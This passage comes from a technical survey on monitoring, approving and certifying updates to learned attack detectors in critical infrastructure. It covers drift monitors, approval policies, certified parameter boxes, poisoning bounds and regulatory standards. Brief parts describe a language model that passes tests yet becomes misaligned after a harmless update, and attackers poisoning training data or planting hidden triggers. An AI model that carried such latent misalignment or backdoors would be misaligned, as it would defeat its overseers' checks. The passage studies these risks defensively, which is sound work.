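The tolerance lets the monitor ignore harmless changes. Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a network on clean images of handwritten digits and then tested it on distorted ones. Only moving the digits within the image consistently raised the error rate beyond the tolerance, although this looked like the mildest distortion to a person.

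When the distribution drifts, the monitored quantity is the average error rate since monitoring began, so a long good period delays the warning. Suppose a detector gets 5% of its first 1,000 checked verdicts wrong and 25% of the later ones. With a tolerance of five points, the average must pass 10% before a warning, which takes another 333 checked verdicts, and more to rule out chance. Smaller increases in the error rate take longer to detect. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) finds that the expected delay of a related method is inversely related to the size of the increase in loss.

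The guarantee also limits only false warnings, so a monitor that never issued any warning would satisfy it. If a new malware family makes up 0.1% of files and the detector misses all of it, the overall error rate rises by 0.1 percentage points. With a five-point tolerance, the method correctly classifies this rise as harmless and never issues a warning.

### Betting against "nothing has changed"

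Another group of monitors, called conformal test martingales, can work without labels. The program gives each input a score, such as the detector's own uncertainty, and computes p, the share of reference scores that are no higher. If nothing has changed, p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. An imaginary gambler starts with one unit of wealth and bets that p will be unusually high or low:

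wealthₜ = wealthₜ₋₁ × (1 + η(pₜ − ½))

The gambler chooses the bet η before seeing pₜ. When nothing has changed, the factor averages 1, so no strategy makes money on average. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the gambler's wealth ever reaches 1/α is then at most α. To keep the risk of ever giving a false warning to at most 5%, the program warns when wealth reaches 20. If every new p is 0.9 and the bet is 1, wealth grows by 40% per input and passes 20 after nine inputs.

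The standard version ranks each score among all the scores seen so far. After a shift, the new scores join the comparison group and soon look ordinary. Later versions compare new scores only with a fixed reference set and charge the gambler a penalty for the set's limited size. Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, found that one such version reacted slowly after a long quiet period. In one simulation, its median delay was 24 observations when the shift came immediately and 216 when it came after 4,000 normal observations. The delay grew because the method learned its bets using the best constant bet in hindsight as its regret benchmark, and any constant bet loses money throughout the quiet period.

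Liu and colleagues divide the initial wealth among many gamblers. One starts betting at each time step, and each holds their share as cash until then, so a gambler who starts just after the shift has lost nothing by then. In a test with 8,000 clean photographs followed by corrupted ones, the median detection delay fell from 245 images to 51. They also prove that any method that limits the chance of ever giving a false warning must take longer to detect later shifts, with a delay that grows with the logarithm of the time before the shift.

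The fixed reference set may be unrepresentative by chance, which adds a second risk. Allowing 5% for this risk and 5% for the betting keeps the total chance of a false warning to at most 9.75%. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) instead builds the uncertainty about the reference data into the betting rule, so a single limit covers both risks. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) reuses one frozen reference set without such a proof, and reports only the false-alarm rate measured on test streams.

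A monitor that warns about any shift in the data will also warn about harmless ones, such as a new pump. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses labelled data and reweights the old examples to match mild changes in the inputs. It warns only if the reweighting fails or the relation between inputs and labels changes. On three datasets where that relation changed, WATCH warned after an average of 116 to 190 examples, compared with 537 to 803 for Podkopaev and Ramdas's method at the same 1% limit on false warnings.

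The theorem behind the guarantee in *WATCH* assumes that new data can depend on which earlier observations occurred, but not on their order. Early versions of the paper omitted this assumption. Prinster and colleagues later published a counterexample with three observations and corrected the theorem. The correction did not affect their experiments.

Liu and colleagues assume that normal scores are independent, but in a plant, a tank that is nearly full now was probably nearly full 30 seconds ago. One long pumping cycle could produce hundreds of similar scores and cause a false warning that the proof doesn't cover. Taking one reading an hour would reduce the dependence, but a delay of 51 observations would then last more than two days.

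Operators may also prefer a weaker guarantee, that false warnings will be at least a certain time apart on average. In one comparison, Prinster and colleagues set this minimum average at 20,000 observations, which is about a week at one reading every 30 seconds. The weaker guarantee allows faster detection, but false warnings are certain to occur eventually.

Replaying old, normal readings, which defeated every detector in Blakely's tests, would also defeat these label-free monitors, because the data they receive haven't shifted.

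A guarantee about one model's error rate does not apply to its replacement, so after each update engineers have to measure a new normal error rate and restart the monitor. If they release a new model every month and allow each monitor a 5% chance of a false warning, the chance of at least one false warning in a year could reach 46%, even if the monitors are independent.

### Gradual decline through acceptable updates

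Suppose an operator accepts any update that lowers the detection rate by no more than one percentage point, because its tests can't reliably measure smaller losses. Twenty such updates can lower the rate from 95% to 75%. Biostatisticians call this bio-creep, and know it from drug trials in which each new drug only has to be nearly as good as the last one.

In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) studied the problem for diagnostic software after the US medical regulator proposed letting manufacturers plan updates in advance. They call a new model acceptable if it is better on at least one measure and no more than a margin ε worse on any other. For a detector, the measures would be the detection rate and the share of normal events that raise no alarm.

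Even this rule allows performance to decline. In one simulation, ε was five points, and each proposed model was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other. The measure that got worse alternated with each update, so every two updates lowered both measures by 1.25 points. Twenty updates would lower each by 12.5 points.

Feng and colleagues define a bad approval as one where the new model is unacceptable compared with any previously approved model. Their first policy keeps the expected number of bad approvals in a recent window below a limit:

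E[bad approvals in the last W time points] ≤ α

The policy tests each proposed model on data collected after the model was submitted. It compares the model with every approved predecessor, from oldest to newest, and stops at the first failure. Each proposal has its own permitted error probability, and the probabilities that count towards the window must add up to no more than α. With α = 0.2 and 20 proposals, for example, each could have a 1% error probability. If all the test results are correct, 20 updates together can lose no more than the margin allowed for a single update.

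A second policy allows more bad approvals as the number of improvements grows. It limits the expected number of bad approvals divided by one plus the expected number of new benchmarks, where a benchmark is an approved model that has proved better than the previous benchmark. If the denominator counted all approvals, a manufacturer could easily inflate it by alternating between two nearly equal models.

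The table shows the results of the simulation with deteriorating proposals, averaged over 50 runs of 200 time points.

| Policy | Compares a new model with | Models approved, including the first | Final detection rate | Final false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | – | 1.0 | 78.8% | 21.3% |
| Reset | The latest approved model | 9.9 | 71.5% | 28.1% |
| Baseline | The first model | 2.2 | 77.9% | 22.2% |
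| Bad approval count | All approved models | 2.0 | 77.8% | 21.9% |
| Bad approval ratio | All approved models | 1.9 | 77.7% | 21.8% |

Comparing each update only with the model it replaces, probably the most natural choice for an engineer, allowed the decline. Comparing each update with the first model worked here but did worse when proposals first improved and then alternated between getting worse and better. The policy finished with a detection rate of 74.9% there, against 79.9% for the bad-approval-count policy, because a weak first model is easy to match.

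The protection slows improvement somewhat. When every proposed update was a large improvement, the average detection rate over the whole period was 75.3% with the bad-approval-count policy, 77.1% with Reset and 79.0% when every update was deployed immediately. That loss seems acceptable for a detector whose failures are hard to notice.

The proofs assume that the data are independent and come from an unchanging distribution. Each test combines observations from several time points to predict which model will be better afterwards. If the ranking of the models keeps changing, the model that did better in the test may perform worse later. When Feng and colleagues simulated such reversals, the bad-approval-count policy finished with a detection rate of 63.3%, compared with 77.3% for the original model. They recommend checking that the rankings are reasonably stable before using either policy,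 and suggest a full expert review every couple of years.

A better detection rate can also hide negative flips, so an update could pass these tests even if it no longer detects any variant of the trojan that most threatens the site. Engineers could test each important malware family separately, with its own margin, but they would then need enough test samples for every family.

### Approving updates when the data change

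Feng's later method, learning to approve, drops the assumption of an unchanging distribution and adds the option to abstain. Abstaining has a fixed cost, d, which could represent an analyst's time. The program runs several approval strategies at once, from releasing every update immediately to always abstaining, and weights them with the exponentially weighted forecaster. Feng proves that, with suitable settings, the average loss stays below

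d + ε

where ε is a chosen margin. Unlike a regret bound, this is a limit on the loss itself, because always abstaining is one of the strategies and its cost is known.

The proof still requires the data to change slowly enough that no candidate model's expected loss moves by more than a known amount V between the recent past and the present. This assumption lets the program use a higher learning rate. In an example with d = 0.15, ten strategies, 50 time points and V = 0.3, the rate can be nearly three times what the classical bound allows for the same limit on average loss.

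Feng tested the method on records from more than 40,000 intensive-care patients, using a model that predicts hospital deaths. The original model's loss rose from 0.08 to 0.10 over ten years. Learning to approve kept the average loss near 0.08. Releasing every retrained model without testing did slightly better, at 0.075, but nobody could have known beforehand that this happened to be safe on those data. In the simulations, the version with 12 strategies matched or beat the best of four fixed strategies, whether the data were stable or shifting.

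Feng acknowledges that the method controls only one measure and assumes correct labels for a representative sample at every step. Abstention is also less useful in security than in a hospital that can order another test. A detector that abstains on everything meets the guarantee but would leave analysts with far more files than they can review.

### Attackers who react

A regret bound holds for any sequence of events, but it compares the detector's losses with those a fixed model would have had on the same sequence. If the fixed model had been deployed instead, the attacker might have sent something else. So even when regret is low, another detector might have served the operator better.

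Attackers can also exploit the approval schedule. An attacker who has found a way past a new model can wait to use it until the model has passed its tests and entered service. The test data then contain no sign of the weakness, and the attacker has deliberately violated the assumption that test data resemble later data.

Feng's guarantee assumes a limit, V, on the speed of change, which causes problems however engineers measure the loss. If they average the loss over all events, it hardly changes when a rare attack starts to succeed, so the assumption holds but the guarantee doesn't protect against that attack. If they measure the loss only on attacks, the miss rate can jump from 5% to 100% overnight, so V has to be close to 1 and the bound guarantees almost nothing.

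Limits on false warnings apply only while the data distribution stays the same. An attacker can send unusual but harmless traffic to trigger genuine shift warnings until staff stop responding or retrain the detector on that traffic.

### Labels that are rare, late or missing

In most organisations, analysts investigate alarms and little else, so a missed attack either gets no label or is recorded as normal. The measured miss rate is zero whatever the true rate is. An adaptive threshold therefore receives no misses to correct for, a risk monitor registers no increase, and an approval test compares models only on attacks that some detector has already caught.

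Random checks remove this bias, but they are slow when attacks are rare. At 80 checks a day, with one attack per million events, analysts would expect to find one attack every 34 years. Suppose an update changes the verdict on 4% of attacks, with half newly detected and half newly missed. An approval test would need about 4,000 labelled attacks to show that detection has fallen by less than one percentage point, with a 1% error probability and an 80% chance of success. A large antivirus company can collect that many for common malware, but a waterworks can't collect that many attacks on its own systems.

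If labels take three weeks to settle, a risk monitor's warning comes at least three weeks late. If the detector is also updated every month, each version will have labels for only about its first nine days in service by the time it is replaced. Less frequent updates would give engineers time to check each version, but would keep older models in use for longer.

Engineers can also create labelled attacks by injecting simulated ones into recorded data. This provides thousands of examples with immediate, correct labels and satisfies the independence assumption by design. The resulting guarantee covers attacks drawn from the simulator, so its value depends on how closely real attacks resemble the simulated ones.

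## Formal verification of model updates

Formal verification of updates aims to rule out some problems before training can cause them, whereas testing a new version of a detector or monitoring it in service reveals them only afterward. Engineers write a specification, the precise property that every future version must keep, such as catching at least 90% of a given class of attacks. They then prove that no permitted change to the parameters can violate it, whatever data the update uses.

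Testing the current model can't establish that it will stay safe after an update. In *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) show that a language model can pass all standard tests of its outputs and still become severely misaligned after one harmless update. A tiny detector that computes its score as u × v × x can fail in the same way. Its scores are identical whether u = v = 1 or u = 10 and v = 0.1, so no test of inputs and outputs can tell the two versions apart. Suppose an update lowers the score of one benign file, using a step size of 0.1 and a loss that rises by one unit per unit of u × v. The product then falls from 1 to 0.81 in the first version and to about −9 in the second, which reverses the sign of every score. Bakman and colleagues conclude that certification has to examine the parameters, the update rule or the behaviour after the update.

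### Safe updates and locally invariant domains

Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, offer the most direct attempt at such a proof. Let θ be the current parameters, D′ a new dataset and M(θ, D′) the change that training on D′ proposes. The update mechanism M is δ-safe if, for every possible D′,

E[φ(θ + M(θ, D′), x, y)] ≤ δ

Here φ measures how bad a verdict is, and E is the average over the old data. If the old data are known attacks, φ is 1 for a missed attack and 0 for a caught one, and δ is 10%, then the model must still catch at least 90% of those attacks after every possible update. "Every possible D′" includes mislabelled and poisoned datasets.

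The current model must already satisfy the specification, since D′ could be empty. A mechanism that never changes the model is then δ-safe, because the definition sets no requirement for performance on the new data.

To allow some learning, the researchers look for a locally invariant domain, which is a connected region of parameter settings that contains θ and in which every setting satisfies the specification. Any update that ends inside the region is safe, however the program arrived at it. The point θ alone is such a region, so they look for a large one. Searching over regions of every shape is intractable, and the simplest workable shape is a box, which gives each parameter its own lower and upper limit.

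### Building a box and keeping updates inside it

Consider a detector with two adjustable parameters:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ − 1

The detector raises an alarm if the score is above zero. At present w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0.5. Attack A, with inputs (2, 1), scores 1.5, and attack B, with inputs (1, 1), scores 0.5. The specification requires the detector to keep catching both attacks.

1. **Draw a box.** Let w₁ move by up to r₁ in either direction, and w₂ by up to r₂.
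2. **Bound the outputs.** Within the box, the lowest possible score is 1.5 − 2r₁ − r₂ for A and 0.5 − r₁ − r₂ for B. The box is safe if both are above zero.
3. **Enlarge the box.** Attack B requires r₁ + r₂ to stay below 0.5, so the largest safe box has both widths just under 0.25. With 0.24, w₁ can range from 0.76 to 1.24 and w₂ from 0.26 to 0.74.
4. **Project each update into the box.** Suppose new data push the parameters to (0.9, −0.2), where B would score −0.3 and escape. The program moves each parameter to its nearest permitted value, giving (0.9, 0.26). B now scores 0.16, so the detector still catches it.
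5. **Intersect the boxes.** The detector has now learned some new attacks, and a second box protects them, with w₁ from 0.85 to 1.50 and w₂ from 0.10 to 0.50. Later updates must stay inside both boxes, which leaves 0.85 to 1.24 and 0.26 to 0.50. The permitted area is less than half what it was.

Interval bound propagation computes the range of possible outputs for each layer of a neural network and passes that range to the next layer. It takes at most four times as much computing as an ordinary run. Its bounds always contain the true range but may be much wider. Suppose a value inside the network lies between 1 and 2, two later units copy it, and the output subtracts one copy from the other. The true output is always 0, but the method treats the copies as independent and returns a range from −1 to 1.

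With thousands of parameters, the program finds the box by trying to maximise

size of the box + λ × (δ − worst-case error)

The search alternates between adjusting the box's limits and adjusting λ, the penalty for exceeding the permitted error. It uses a smooth substitute for accuracy because accuracy changes in jumps. The program then certifies the finished box using true accuracy.

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues found that the boxes that left most room for learning a new task appeared early in the search. The later, larger boxes seemed to grow by widening the ranges of parameters that hardly affected the output, while the important parameters stayed almost fixed. The researchers therefore save several boxes during the search and let each update use the one that suits it best.

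A certificate of this kind also limits negative flips. The program counts an attack as certified only if every setting in the box catches it, so no permitted update can miss that attack. Because the box stays fixed across updates, small losses can't add up to a large one. Approval policies address this danger with statistical testing.

### The finite-sample correction and rare attacks

So far the certificate covers only the examples used to compute it. To extend it to future examples from the same source, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues subtract a margin based on Hoeffding's inequality:

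margin = √(ln(1/b) / (2N))

N is the number of test examples, and b is the accepted probability that the guarantee is wrong. The table uses b = 1% and a guaranteed detection rate of 90%.

| Attacks in the test, N | Margin | Share that the whole box must catch |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 33.9 points | Out of reach |
| 100 | 15.2 points | Out of reach |
| 1,000 | 4.8 points | 94.8% |
| 10,000 | 1.5 points | 91.5% |

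If the specification is about attacks, only attacks count towards N. A test set of 10,000 events with 1% attacks has an N of 100. Engineers could certify overall accuracy instead and get the 1.5-point margin, but that guarantee could hold for a detector that misses every attack.

When every setting in the box catches every test attack, the calculation used earlier for a static detector gives a tighter bound than Hoeffding's inequality. With 44 test attacks, engineers can state with 99% confidence that the detection rate will stay above 90%, because 0.9⁴⁴ is just under 1%. If even one attack were uncertified, they would need more than 44 test attacks for the same guarantee.

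Both calculations rest on the same assumptions as that earlier test, and the attacks must also not have been used to choose the box. The paper describes a held-out test set, but its published algorithm uses the same data for training and for computing the box. An implementation should keep separate examples for the certificate. Saving several boxes also increases the margin. In the digit experiments, the search could save ten, and certifying all ten at once with 1,000 examples raises the margin from 4.8 to 5.9 points.

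If the specification is a fixed list, such as 500 named malware samples, no margin is needed. The proof then covers only those files, not their variants.

### Experiments on digits, images and text

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues first tested the methods on handwritten digits, which a small network learned two at a time. When the network was given the pair each digit belonged to, every method did well. When it had to choose among all the digits learned so far, every method's accuracy fell with each new pair. The box method's measured accuracy was competitive with EWC and learning without forgetting, and it also had a certified minimum accuracy, which those two methods lack.

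A separate test with only two pairs shows how much the guarantee can restrict learning. The table gives accuracy on the new pair, averaged over 15 runs.

| How the program chose the box | Accuracy on the new digits |
|---|---|
| Largest box found | 20% |
| Same, with the 5% of parameters most important to the old digits frozen | 39% |
| Same, with 82.5% frozen after looking at a sample of the new digits | 73% |

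Guessing among the four digits would score 25%, so the plain box allowed almost no useful learning. The other two results varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of about 25 points for the first and 15 to 18 for the second. To get the best result, the program also needed a sample of the future task when it built the box. A hospital that plans to add a known disease to its software may have such a sample, but a security team seldom has examples of future attacks.

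Stored old examples also let the program compute a fresh box around the latest parameters instead of intersecting ever more boxes. With the largest store, of 15,000 examples, the method beat A-GEM, a replay-based method, at naming digits. But each fresh box used only 200 examples from each earlier task, which gives a margin of 10.7 points at b = 1%.

For photographs of animals and vehicles, the researchers trained an 18-layer network on the first task and then retrained only its last layer. This makes verification much easier because interval bounds on a final linear layer are exact for a single example, with no later layer to widen them. Retraining only the last layer also limits what the model can learn, because the frozen layers may compute the same features for a new attack as for normal activity.

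The text experiments likewise changed only a final layer, on top of frozen language models from five companies. The researchers trained this layer to recognise hate speech in one collection of online comments, certified a box and updated the layer on five other collections. In another test, they trained it to judge the sentiment of English reviews and updated it on other languages. The specification was a minimum balanced accuracy on the original data. Balanced accuracy gives each class equal weight however rare it is, so it would also suit a detector better than ordinary accuracy.

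In both text tests, the certified minimum was high enough to be informative, and measured accuracy on the original data stayed above it. Accuracy on the new data was sometimes slightly lower than the comparison method's and sometimes equal or higher. But the comparison results in each test came from a single language model, M2-BERT for hate speech and Voyage-3 for sentiment. When a box built on another company's model scored higher, the reason could be a better language model.

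### InterContiNet

*Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints* (Wołczyk, Piczak and colleagues, 2022) introduced InterContiNet, the first method to use parameter boxes against forgetting. InterContiNet trains the centre of the box on each new task, then shrinks the box until the worst-case accuracy within it reaches a chosen fraction of the measured accuracy. Each box lies inside the previous one. In one experiment, the fraction was set to 95% and the network reached 95.3% accuracy on its first task, so its accuracy on that task could never fall below about 90.5% (0.95 × 95.3%).

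The table shows average accuracy after learning five pairs of digits.

| Task | EWC | Learning without forgetting | InterContiNet | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose within a known pair | 97.0% | 97.0% | 98.9% | 99.7% |
| Same two labels for every pair | 76.9% | 82.8% | 77.8% | 99.0% |
| Name any of the ten digits | 18.9% | 49.4% | 40.7% | 98.5% |

The setting in the middle row is closest to that of a detector that sorts each month's files into malicious and benign. InterContiNet finished 21 points behind joint training there, so a site that can retrain on all its data would lose a lot of performance in exchange for the guarantee. The last row also shows that being competitive with the usual methods at classifying digits is a low standard.

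Wołczyk and colleagues compute their guarantee on the training data, so it may not hold for new examples, even from the same source. They also avoid batch normalisation, a common component that rescales values using running averages, because these averages could change after certification. Very long sequences of tasks could shrink the box to nothing.

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues search for a large box instead of shrinking an initial one, and add the margin for finite samples. They report that InterContiNet's boxes often collapsed in their tests. Their method took 43 seconds to learn two pairs of digits, compared with 70 for InterContiNet and 16 for ordinary training. Computing the box accounted for 13 of the 27 extra seconds over ordinary training. Computing time is a minor obstacle for a small model.

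### SafeAdapt and safe actions

*SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) applies the box method to reinforcement learning. Engineers supply a rule that marks each action in each situation as safe or unsafe. The program lists every situation with at least one unsafe action, then finds a box in which the model's preferred action is always safe.

The proof uses a sufficient condition for safety. If a situation has M safe actions and the model gives them a combined probability above M/(1 + M), its most probable action must be safe. This is because at least one safe action then has a probability above 1/(1 + M), while all the unsafe actions together have less than that. With two safe actions, the combined probability has to exceed two thirds.

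The researchers trained a model to cross a simulated frozen lake with holes in the ice, then retrained it on a lake with different holes. They repeated this ten times.

| Retraining method | Dangerous squares handled safely, old lake | Safe crossings, old lake | Goal reached, new lake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 88% | 10% | 100% |
| EWC | 94% | 60% | 100% |
| SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 100% |

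These grids had 16 squares. On a 64-square grid, SafeAdapt kept its perfect safety record on the old lake but did slightly worse on the new one.

In a second game, the model had to collect good apples and avoid poisoned ones. After retraining with SafeAdapt, it still chose safely in every dangerous situation in the old game, but its average reward there fell from 1.96 to 0.91. The specification required the model to avoid poisoned apples but not to collect good ones. It also covered only the old game, so the box would not have prevented the model from choosing a poisoned apple in the new one.

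The method needs a finite list of situations. Engineers could perhaps write one for a program that responds to alarms by choosing among a few actions. But sensor readings vary continuously, so engineers can't list every reading a detector might receive.

### SHIELD and small changes to an input

Krukowski, Gorczyca and colleagues (2025), in *SHIELD*, use interval bounds to certify that no sufficiently small change to an input can alter the model's answer, and try to preserve this resistance as the model learns new tasks. One network, called a hypernetwork, generates a separate set of parameters for each task. Later training penalizes changes to the parameters it generated for earlier tasks.

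By their theorem, a certificate survives an update if the update changes no score by more than half the margin. The margin is the lowest possible score of the correct class minus the highest possible score of any other class, over all permitted changes to the input.

As printed, though, the theorem measures the change in scores only at the original input, which isn't enough. Suppose a detector compares a malicious score of wx + c with a benign score of 0, and an attacker can change x = 1 by up to 0.1. With w = 0 and c = 1, the malicious score is 1 everywhere in that range. An update to w = 20 and c = −19 leaves the score at x = 1 unchanged, so it meets the condition. But at x = 0.9 the score is −1, and the detector misses the attack. A valid condition would have to limit the change over all permitted inputs.

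The training penalty also encourages the condition but can't guarantee it. For this reason, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues left an earlier hypernetwork method from the same group out of their comparison. Still, on a set of images from 100 categories, one version of SHIELD averaged 63% accuracy under a strong attack called AutoAttack, compared with 37% for the best earlier method. The model received the task label for each image, which a detector wouldn't have for incoming traffic.

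### Certified limits on poisoned training data

Projection into a safe box preserves the specification even if an attacker supplies all the new data. It doesn't stop the attacker from preventing useful learning or planting a hidden trigger that the specification doesn't cover. Engineers also need clean old data to compute the box.

In *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024) compute a box of parameters that contains every model an attacker could cause by altering up to n training examples. They do not constrain the training procedure. The box starts as a single point, the initial parameters. At each training step, they bound the possible gradients, allowing for up to n altered examples in the current batch and for any effect of earlier poisoning, and widen the box to include every step that training could take. The worst performance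 of any model in the final box therefore bounds the damage the attacker can do.

If the attacker can insert arbitrary examples, training must also clip each example's gradient, or a single extreme example could move the parameters any distance. Suppose the batch size is 100, the step size is 0.1 and clipping keeps each gradient value between −1 and 1. Replacing one example then moves a parameter by at most 0.1 × 2/100 = 0.002 in that step. Over 1,000 steps with one replacement in each batch, the direct effect could reach 2. The computed box will be even wider, because shifted parameters also change the gradients of clean examples. The certificate therefore weakens as training continues.

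The bounds are also pessimistic because they let the attacker poison different examples for each parameter. Sosnin and colleagues tested the method on energy-consumption, medical-imaging and driving data.

Other researchers limit poisoning by dividing the training data among many models and taking a majority vote. With 101 models, each poisoned example can change at most one vote. If 81 models classify a file as malicious and 20 as benign, an attacker would need to poison at least 31 examples to reverse the verdict. The drawback is that each model learns from only about 1% of the data. Some certified defences against poisoning, including BagFlip and PECAN, have been tested on malware data.

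### Applying certified updates to detectors

None of the experiments with *Provably Safe Model Updates*, InterContiNet, SafeAdapt or SHIELD used malware or network intrusion data. Their results therefore show little about how much a real detector could learn within a safe box. The digit test, where accuracy on the new pair was 20%, suggests it could learn very little.

Large networks are harder to certify because interval bounds loosen with depth and width. Uncertainty in an early layer passes through every later one, so a safe box may allow almost no change to the early layers. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues acknowledge that these layers can become effectively frozen. For a deep detector, certified updating may amount to retraining only the last layer or two.

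Many malware classifiers use decision trees instead of neural networks. Engineers who update these models by adding trees can get a simpler guarantee. If the new trees together can change any score by at most 0.5, every attack that previously scored more than 0.5 above the alarm threshold will still raise an alarm. The guarantee doesn't cover attacks that scored closer to the threshold, and this cap also limits how much the new trees can raise the scores of new attacks.

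Someone also has to write the specification, and an incomplete one can permit a useless detector. If it covers only attacks, a detector that flags everything satisfies it, so it must also limit false alarms. Engineers have to include the site's alert rule and compute bounds for whole sequences of readings, because catching single readings doesn't ensure that an alarm sounds. The proof also assumes that the threshold and the way input data is prepared stay the same.

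A specification can also become outdated. When normal behaviour changes, for example after a pump replacement, engineers have to remove the old readings from the specification and compute a new box.

A plant could use certified updates for small adjustments between full retrainings. If the program repeatedly has to pull parameters back to the edge of the box, fitting the new data probably requires a larger change than the proof allows. Engineers should then retrain the detector without the box, test it as a new model and certify a new box around it.

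## Certification and change control in critical infrastructure

In the power, water and transport sectors, an update may need approval from safety assessors, regulators and the operator's own managers, even if engineers have good test results or a proof that it is safe. These parties usually approve one fixed version of a system, but a detector that keeps updating itself has no fixed version for them to approve.

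### Approving a version and approving a process

Engineers identify a version of a security model exactly, often by a hash of its files, then test it and record the results. An assessor then approves that version. If it later misses an attack, investigators can run the same version on the same readings and find out why.

After any change, the recorded results come from an earlier version of the system, so the assessor has to ask which ones still hold. With ordinary software, engineers can often narrow down which results a change could affect. For example, a fix to the module that prints reports shouldn't affect the valve controls if the two share no code or data. But retraining a neural network can change every parameter, so engineers can't assume that any of the old results still hold.

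Alternatively, an assessor can approve the process that produces new versions. The vendor writes a plan that specifies what may change, which data it will use, which tests each version must pass and who can stop a release. Versions that follow the plan need no separate approval. Some of the tests could be statistical approval policies or proofs about permitted updates.

If a vendor releases a version every month and an assessor needs six weeks to review each one, a year's releases would take 72 weeks to review. The assessor could keep up by reviewing one plan for the updates and auditing a few releases, but a mistake in reviewing the plan can affect every version released under it, not just one.

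### The joint guidance of December 2025

The guidance on AI in operational technology from CISA and its partners, nine agencies in seven countries, is the most direct official advice on this problem. The agencies list drift as a known risk and warn that changes to a production process can cause it. The effects of drift can include lost productivity and reduced safety.

They recommend testing in stages. Operators start on test equipment, where simple simulations allow quick repetition, then move to realistic non-production systems that include physical hardware. The AI system should go into production for further tests only after sufficient testing on those systems. Simulated controllers can speed up the work when the physical effects don't matter.

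The agencies say that if an AI system only makes recommendations, staff can handle them through the site's existing procedure for approving changes. But they urge caution with systems that directly influence control, because a problem can escalate before anyone notices. They advise operators to limit such control unless a human is involved, and to add points where a person must intervene if the AI is changing the control logic.

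Operators should set performance and safety thresholds below which the site returns to non-AI systems, and plan how staff would bypass or replace the AI. For a detector, the replacement might be fixed limits on tank levels and a list of permitted network connections. These rules would catch fewer attacks, but engineers know exactly what they do.

The agencies warn that AI systems may not meet the rigorous safety certification standards that critical infrastructure requires, and that international technical standards for AI mostly concern office computing. They also consider large language models almost certainly unsuitable for making safety decisions.

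In their guidance, CISA and its partners ask operators to keep updating models with new OT data, to improve precision and reduce errors, and to validate models in simulated environments before deployment. An operator can do both by regularly releasing tested updates. A detector that learns from every reading can't meet the second request, because its parameters change again before anyone can validate them. CISA and its partners don't say this explicitly, and they don't specify which tests an update must pass or whether a recalculated alarm threshold counts as an update.

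If a waterworks needs to update its security model because it has replaced its pumps, a simulator of the old pumps is a poor test of the update. Engineers have to correct the simulator first, which may take weeks of readings from the new pumps.

The agencies state that the document imposes no requirements and overrides no existing legal obligations, so operators have to look elsewhere for binding rules.

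### Functional safety standards

Functional safety concerns equipment that has to act correctly to prevent harm, such as a switch that stops a pump before a tank overflows. The main general standard is IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission. It defines four safety integrity levels (SILs). For a safety function that is needed no more than once a year, the levels limit the average probability that it fails when needed:

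| Level | Probability of failure when needed |
|---|---|
| SIL 1 | Below 1 in 10 |
| SIL 2 | Below 1 in 100 |
| SIL 3 | Below 1 in 1,000 |
| SIL 4 | Below 1 in 10,000 |

A detector that catches 80% of attacks fails one time in five, which wouldn't meet the lowest safety integrity level in IEC 61508. This comparison favors the detector, because the standard also requires evidence about how engineers designed and built the system. An attacker can also look for the cases the detector misses, whereas wear makes a relay fail regardless of the consequences. The standard calls for a security analysis if malicious action is reasonably foreseeable, but its probability targets don't measure how well a system withstands an attacker.

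Under the 2010 edition, engineers must analyse the impact of a software change before making it. If the change affects safety, they must return to the appropriate stage of development and repeat the later stages. The standard also lists AI-based fault correction and dynamic reconfiguration, in which a system rearranges itself while running, as "not recommended" from SIL 2 upwards. Engineers who use either must justify the choice. This doesn't ban learned detectors, but it shows that the standard's writers had little trust in safety software that changes itself.

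ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report, divides AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards can cover the first class. The second needs additional measures to make up for what those standards can't establish, and no known set of measures is sufficient for the third. An extensively tested frozen neural network might belong to the second class. A network that learns without limits while in service looks more like the third, although the report doesn't classify attack detectors specifically.

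The same report distinguishes AI that is part of a safety function from AI that engineers have isolated so that it can't affect one. Isolation is probably the easiest solution for a detector. If a float switch stops the pump regardless of the detector's output, the assessor can certify the switch and leave the detector out of the safety case, the documented argument that the plant is safe. Engineers must then show that no update to the detector can interfere with the switch, for example by overloading a shared network. They also can't claim any safety benefit from the detector.

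### Configuration rules for the North American grid

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes mandatory security standards for the high-voltage grid. One of them, CIP-010-4, took effect in October 2022 and covers configuration changes. A utility must keep a baseline for each covered system, which records:

- the operating system or firmware
- installed commercial, open-source and custom software
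- network ports that others can reach
- security patches

The utility must authorise and document any change from the baseline and update the record within 30 days. Before the change, it must identify which required security controls the change could weaken, and afterwards check that they still work. For the control systems whose failure would harm the grid most, it must also first test changes in a test environment where technically feasible, or in production in a way that limits harm.

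The rules extend to systems that monitor electronic access, so they probably cover many network intrusion detectors. But the baseline doesn't explicitly include a model's parameters. If a vendor delivers a retrained model as version 4.2 of its software, the version number changes and the utility has to follow the procedure. If version 4.1 retrains itself overnight, every item in the baseline may stay the same. On a literal reading, the rule then doesn't apply, even though the retrained model, unlike the vendor's release, is untested. An auditor might well read the rule more strictly, and a utility can avoid the problem by adding a hash of the model and its threshold to its own baseline.

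If a utility treated each nightly update to a self-learning detector as a change, it would have to authorise 365 changes a year and assess their effects, which is unrealistic if a person reviews each one. Quarterly releases would reduce the number to four.

The question will soon matter to more utilities. In June 2025 the US energy regulator approved another standard, CIP-015-1, which requires utilities to monitor traffic inside certain protected networks and detect anomalous activity. The first compliance deadlines fall in 2028. The standard doesn't require a learned detector, but many products that do this monitoring use one.

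### Learning systems under the EU AI Act

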